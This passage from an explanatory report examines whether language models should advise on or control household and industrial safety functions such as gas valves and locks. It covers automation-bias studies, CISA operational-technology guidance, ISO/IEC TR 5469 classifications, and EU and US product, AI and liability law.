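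The case for an advisory model is much stronger for hazards that nobody was watching for. If no resident ever checks the gas detector's age, a model that reminds them to replace it in 85% of cases is a clear improvement.

### Conditions for useful advice

The person needs to see the raw readings. In the home, the tablet could show "gas: 0% of alarm level, updated 14 seconds ago" next to the model's summary, and the detector could have its own display. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. Checking also has to be easy, because people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

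Alarms should not depend on the model. If the gas detector triggers its own siren, a model that misses the leak can't prevent the residents from being warned. The model may explain an alarm, but it should not be able to delay or silence one.

The person also needs enough time to check the model's advice and act on it. Suppose leaking gas takes ten minutes to reach an explosive level, the detector responds after three, the model's message arrives a minute later, and a resident needs two minutes to reach the valve. The resident then has four minutes to notice the message, check it and decide what to do. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, propose a display that shows operators how long they have before the reactor shuts down automatically. The display also shows whether the sensor signals are valid and lists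 several possible diagnoses, with a confidence level for each.

Having time is of little use without the authority to act. An operator who needs a manager's permission to overrule the model will probably do so less often. In experiments that Stein reviews, people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, but having to follow a procedure did not give the same protection.

Showing users how uncertain the advice is can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from 2026, tested this with 72 doctors and advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). Each rating was an average from three models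 of different families. A model's rating of its own answer may be less useful, since Rabanser and colleagues found little progress in models' ability to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

Adding explanations does not reliably make up for bad advice. In the study where biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points from their unaided level, biased advice with explanations lowered it by 9.1 points, and the difference was not statistically significant. *From Text to Trust* (2025) likewise found that adding a language model's analysis to AI advice did not significantly change people's accuracy or how much they relied on the advice.

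People also need practice without the model. Aviation training works better when instructors make the automation fail on purpose than when they only warn that it might. *Trusting the Tool* lists having operators record their own judgement before they see the model's among the methods that reduce over-reliance. At home, people could practise by closing the gas valve by hand twice a year.

### People make mistakes too

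One objection is that this effort protects the judgement of someone whose decisions may be worse than the model's. HSE's typical figure for an operator is one failure in ten demands, and clinicians fail more often than that on difficult cases. Stein cites a study of chest-pain decisions in which doctors were right 47% of the time for one group of patients and 63% for another. With advice from GPT-4, these figures rose to 65% and 80%.

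The model may even do better without the person. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, who scored 76% with a language model and 74% without one. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors working without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which AI advice improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors working with the AI were not reliably better than the AI alone.

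These results are good evidence against assuming that a person always makes a system safer. But they are weaker evidence for giving a model control of a valve, because the tests used written cases in which someone had already collected the relevant facts, whereas a model in a home might receive an hour-old gas reading without a timestamp.

For many physical hazards, a fixed automatic device is also an option, alongside a person or a language model. The illustrative detector and spring-closed valve fail in 0.155% of leaks, about 65 times less often than HSE's typical operator. They also work while everyone is asleep, when probably nobody would use the four minutes available to check a message. A fixed automatic device is the better choice whenever a simple sensor can recognise the danger and people are too slow to respond.

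The objection is stronger when no simple sensor can recognise the danger. A robot may need a model to tell a toddler from a cushion, and by the time a person has read a warning, the robot may have hit the child. Letting the model stop the robot without asking could then be safer than letting it only advise. But the model would no longer be limited to advice, so its missed detections and needless stops would both need limits. Stopping also has to be harmless, as it usually is for a robot vacuum but not for a ventilator.

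## What do laws, standards and safety agencies require?

No law or standard appears to set a failure rate for a language model that controls a physical device. The most direct official advice is the guidance on operational technology (OT) that CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven other agencies published on 3 December 2025. The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

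They give two reasons, which are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own in industrial settings and that it can produce a plausible but false answer or reading. An operator who receives false information could let equipment run in an unsafe condition, damage it or stop production unnecessarily.

The agencies do not define a "safety decision", but they use "safety" to mean functional safety, so deciding whether to close a gas valve during a leak would count. It is less clear whether giving advice counts, because elsewhere in the guidance the agencies accept AI recommendations to operators. The guidance most naturally means that a language model may inform a person's safety decision but should not make it.

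### Where the agencies place AI in a plant

The guidance sorts established and potential uses of AI by plant level.

| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | Supplying data to train predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Detecting early signs of a fault and alerting operators |
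| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predicting maintenance needs and recommending actions to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows, and analysis of plant data |

The level 1 examples show that the agencies do not object to every use of machine learning near a safety-related task. A small model that sorts vibration readings into "normal" and "abnormal" is much easier to test than a language model that can produce any sentence.

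The agencies prefer that plants push data out, partly for security, because an attacker who takes over the AI system then gains no permanent route into the plant. They recommend one-way transfers through a staging area that staff can audit.

If AI changes control logic, CISA and its partners recommend points at which a person must step in. The trigger can be a safety threshold, a reading from a separate sensor or a change in the plant's state. For example, an AI system might adjust a pump freely until the tank reaches 80% of its pressure limit, after which an engineer must approve each change.

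Operators should also be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control. The agencies advise them to decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must become before they switch, and to add ways of bypassing the AI to their emergency procedures. Before adopting AI, operators should consider whether an established technology already meets their needs.

The guidance is voluntary and does not override existing legal duties. It is also addressed to critical infrastructure, so a company that makes home door locks could reasonably conclude that the guidance is meant for others.

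### How technical standards classify AI

Engineers who want more detail can turn to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024 as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers three relations between AI and safety functions:

- AI works inside the safety function, for example by deciding when to close the gas valve.
- An ordinary safety function protects people from equipment that AI controls.
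- Engineers use AI to design or develop a safety function.

The report also has a classification scheme, one part of which grades how the AI is used. The full scheme appears in an identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report does not include the examples from the illustrative home.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the home |
|---|---|---|
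| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions | A model decides whether to close the gas valve during a leak |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A model checks the gas detector's self-test results |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model writes the code that closes the valve |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions | A model suggests tests for that code |
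| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A model can open the valve, which leads to more leaks |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A model plays music and has no connection to the gas system |

The other part grades the technology. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs extra methods to cover what those standards don't. For Class III, the committee knew of no methods that would reduce the risk enough.

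Deep-learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition. A large language model probably belongs in Class III, because nobody can review its parameters the way they would review a design.

The class matters at every usage level except D, where existing safety methods apply to any AI technology. This supports the design with a separate gas detector and valve, because isolating the model replaces a problem nobody knows how to solve with one engineers solve routinely. Level C is easy to overlook. The report's example is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. The model in the illustrative home did this when the number of leaks rose tenfold after it was allowed to open the valve.

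The technical report gives information but does not impose requirements. Experts in AI and in functional safety are writing its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, together, according to BSI, the British standards body. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* explains that Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 will give examples. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, so that part had more stages to pass before publication.

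*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) suggests recording how often an agent takes unsafe actions, whether it waits for confirmation and whether a person can interrupt it. These measures could support a safety analysis and inform functional-safety standards, but the framework is not itself such a standard.

### Self-evolving safety components in machinery

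Standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. The European Union has four binding laws that could apply to a language model connected to a device. One of these, the Machinery Regulation of 2023, applies from 20 January 2027 and covers products such as industrial robots. Most household appliances fall under other laws.

Under the regulation, an independent body must assess any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning to ensure a safety function. The same applies to such a system built into a machine. Makers of most other machinery can assess their own products.

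The regulation does not define "self-evolving". A model that keeps learning from a factory's data clearly fits the term. The maker of a language model whose parameters are fixed after training could argue that its model does not, but a regulator could answer that the model learned its behaviour from data and that the maker replaces it every few months.

Some requirements for self-evolving control systems apply even if the system has no safety function. An autonomous machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. These requirements could therefore apply to a language model that steers a warehouse robot, again depending on what "self-evolving" means.

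### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its main product-safety duties on "high-risk" systems, which include some safety components. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has changed the definition of a safety component since 27 July 2026. A component now qualifies in either of two ways:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.
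- Its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.

An explanatory recital adds that AI intended only for user assistance, automation or convenience does not perform a safety function. A model that locks the front door on request seems to fit. But the second part of the definition has no exception for convenience, and a model that fails to unlock a door during a fire, or unlocks it at night, can endanger people and property. An injured resident could therefore cite the definition against a home assistant's maker who relies on the recital.

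Under the EU AI Act, an AI system that is a safety component of a product is high-risk only if the product falls under one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act and must be assessed by an outside body. Gas boilers meet both conditions, so a model that shut off a boiler's burner when the flame went out would probably be high-risk. A wireless lock falls under a listed law on radio equipment, but its maker can often certify it without an outside body, so an assistant that only operates the lock on request will probably not be high-risk.

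Safety components in critical infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, are high-risk under a separate provision of the AI Act. The Act's examples include systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

The Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in products. Developers will have to manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The oversight rules mention automation bias, but the Act sets no maximum failure rate.

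A company that lawfully sells at least one unit of a product before the deadline can keep selling that product afterwards without meeting these duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. The European Union does not specify in the Omnibus whether replacing the language model in an otherwise unchanged speaker would count as a significant change.

The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime. The European Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, the regulation's existing safety requirements still apply in full, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. Where there is no harmonised standard, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and consider the state of science and technology.

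### Cybersecurity and compensation

The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 applies to a home assistant whether or not it has a safety function. Its list of "important" products includes general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes and home products with security functions, such as smart door locks and alarm systems. A company can assess its own product in these categories only if it fully applies recognised standards or a suitable certification scheme. Most duties start on 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product.

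The Cyber Resilience Act concerns attacks, so it is relevant to a voice-controlled lock that anyone outside can open by shouting a command. It does little about mistakes that involve no attacker, such as an assistant mishearing its owner and locking the wrong door.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so it applies to language models that read or control devices if they cause a kind of harm the directive covers. It takes effect through each member state's national law and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to prove negligence but must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A court can presume either point if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and it is likely to be true. Companies also remain liable for defects introduced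 by updates under their control.

The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of private data. If an assistant reopened a gas valve and caused an explosion, the injured residents could claim compensation. A claim for belongings stolen after an assistant wrongly unlocked a door is less certain to succeed, because the belongings are arguably neither damaged nor destroyed.

| EU law | Model that operates a lock on request | Model that performs a safety function |
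|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Mostly no for a household lock | Yes in machinery, with outside assessment if it is "self-evolving" |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Probably no, but the definition leaves room for dispute | Yes, if the product or infrastructure is on the AI Act's lists and meets their conditions |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | Usually yes, if the product connects to other devices or a network |
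| Product Liability Directive | Yes, if a defect causes covered damage | Yes, if a defect causes covered damage |

### The United States: advice and control in medicine

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI in physical products. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall of a dangerous lock, but it does not approve most household products before sale. Building codes, industry standards and state liability law cover much of the rest. Some sectors have much more detailed rules, and those for medical devices deal with both AI advice and automatic control.

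The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and clinicians must be able to review the basis for each recommendation rather than rely mainly on the software. In its 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned of automation bias and generally treated software for time-critical decisions as a device. A January 2026 revision gave developers more freedom, for example to offer a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

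Under this approach, whether a system counts as advisory-only depends on what the user can realistically check. A system that advises a resident to close a gas valve within four minutes would be hard to classify as advisory-only, even though the resident makes the final decision.

FDA rules for automated insulin delivery are stricter because the software acts on the patient. A sensor measures glucose, a controller calculates the dose and a pump delivers it. For glucose readings below 70 milligrams per decilitre, the maker of a sensor designed to connect with other devices must show two things with 95% confidence:

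- More than 85% of readings are within 15 milligrams per decilitre of a laboratory measurement.
- More than 98% are within 40 milligrams per decilitre.

The second limit is needed because a system can have a good average and still make dangerously large errors. A similar pair of limits would suit a language model that reads pressure gauges, since being one mark off may be harmless, but reading an almost full tank as empty could cause an accident.

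The three parts of the insulin system can come from different companies. A pump designed to work with other companies' parts must keep delivering safe treatment if it loses contact with the controller. Its maker also needs a plan for how the companies will divide responsibility for handling complaints, investigating faults and reporting injuries.

### An assistant added after the sale

Smart homes rarely have such a plan. Suppose the household in the illustrative home buys a certified lock and later links it to a language model from another company. That company then updates the model, and the updated model unlocks the door at three in the morning in response to a sound on the television. The lock worked as its maker had certified, but the certification did not cover the language model.

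Each company can blame someone else. The lock received a valid command, the hub passed it on, and the assistant's maker may argue that the household should not have given the assistant permission to unlock the door. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, which helps the lock's maker. But courts must also consider how products that people can be expected to connect to the lock might affect its safety. So a lock that accepts an unlock command from any assistant without a code or confirmation could still be defective.

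The household has few regulatory duties. The AI Act imposes none on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. But a business takes on the developer's duties if it changes an AI system's purpose and so makes it high-risk. This could apply to a landlord who sets up a general-purpose assistant to control gas safety in a block of flats, if the system is high-risk under the conditions described above.

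An AI system's intended purpose also depends partly on how its maker describes it. A company could state in the manual that its assistant is for convenience only, while knowing that many customers ask it to check the gas detector. The AI Act counts advertising and sales statements as well as the manual, so a company that advertises "peace of mind while you sleep" would find it harder to deny a safety purpose. The outcome is less clear if the company says nothing and customers discover the use themselves.

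### Arguments over stricter duties

In the Omnibus, the European Union gives reasons for and against special duties for AI. In favour, it cites unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency, which ordinary product law may not address. People other than the buyer can also be hurt, such as a guest who did not choose the assistant or a neighbour who has no way of knowing that it can open a gas valve.

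The main argument against these duties is that they are hard to meet before the supporting standards exist. The standards for high-risk AI and the national bodies meant to supervise and assess it were both late, which made compliance more expensive than lawmakers had expected. The Omnibus also aims to avoid overlaps between the AI Act and machinery law, and to keep AI that poses little danger out of the high-risk category. Disagreement over the product-safety laws delayed the political agreement, which negotiators had expected in late April 2026, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

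These are good reasons to delay detailed paperwork but weaker ones for delaying basic precautions. Makers can put a manual reset button on a gas valve or keep unlock commands out of an assistant's default permissions without waiting for a new AI standard. Both cost little and work with any model.

Treating every assistant that can operate a lock as high-risk would probably be excessive, because most of its mistakes would be harmless and many of the required documents would cover functions such as lighting and music. A narrower duty could apply when an assistant can disable a safety function or make it act more often, which is usage level C in TR 5469. The assistant's maker would have to keep those commands off by default and tell customers what could happen if they turned them on. Stricter rules would then apply to a model that could open the gas valve than to one that could only close it.
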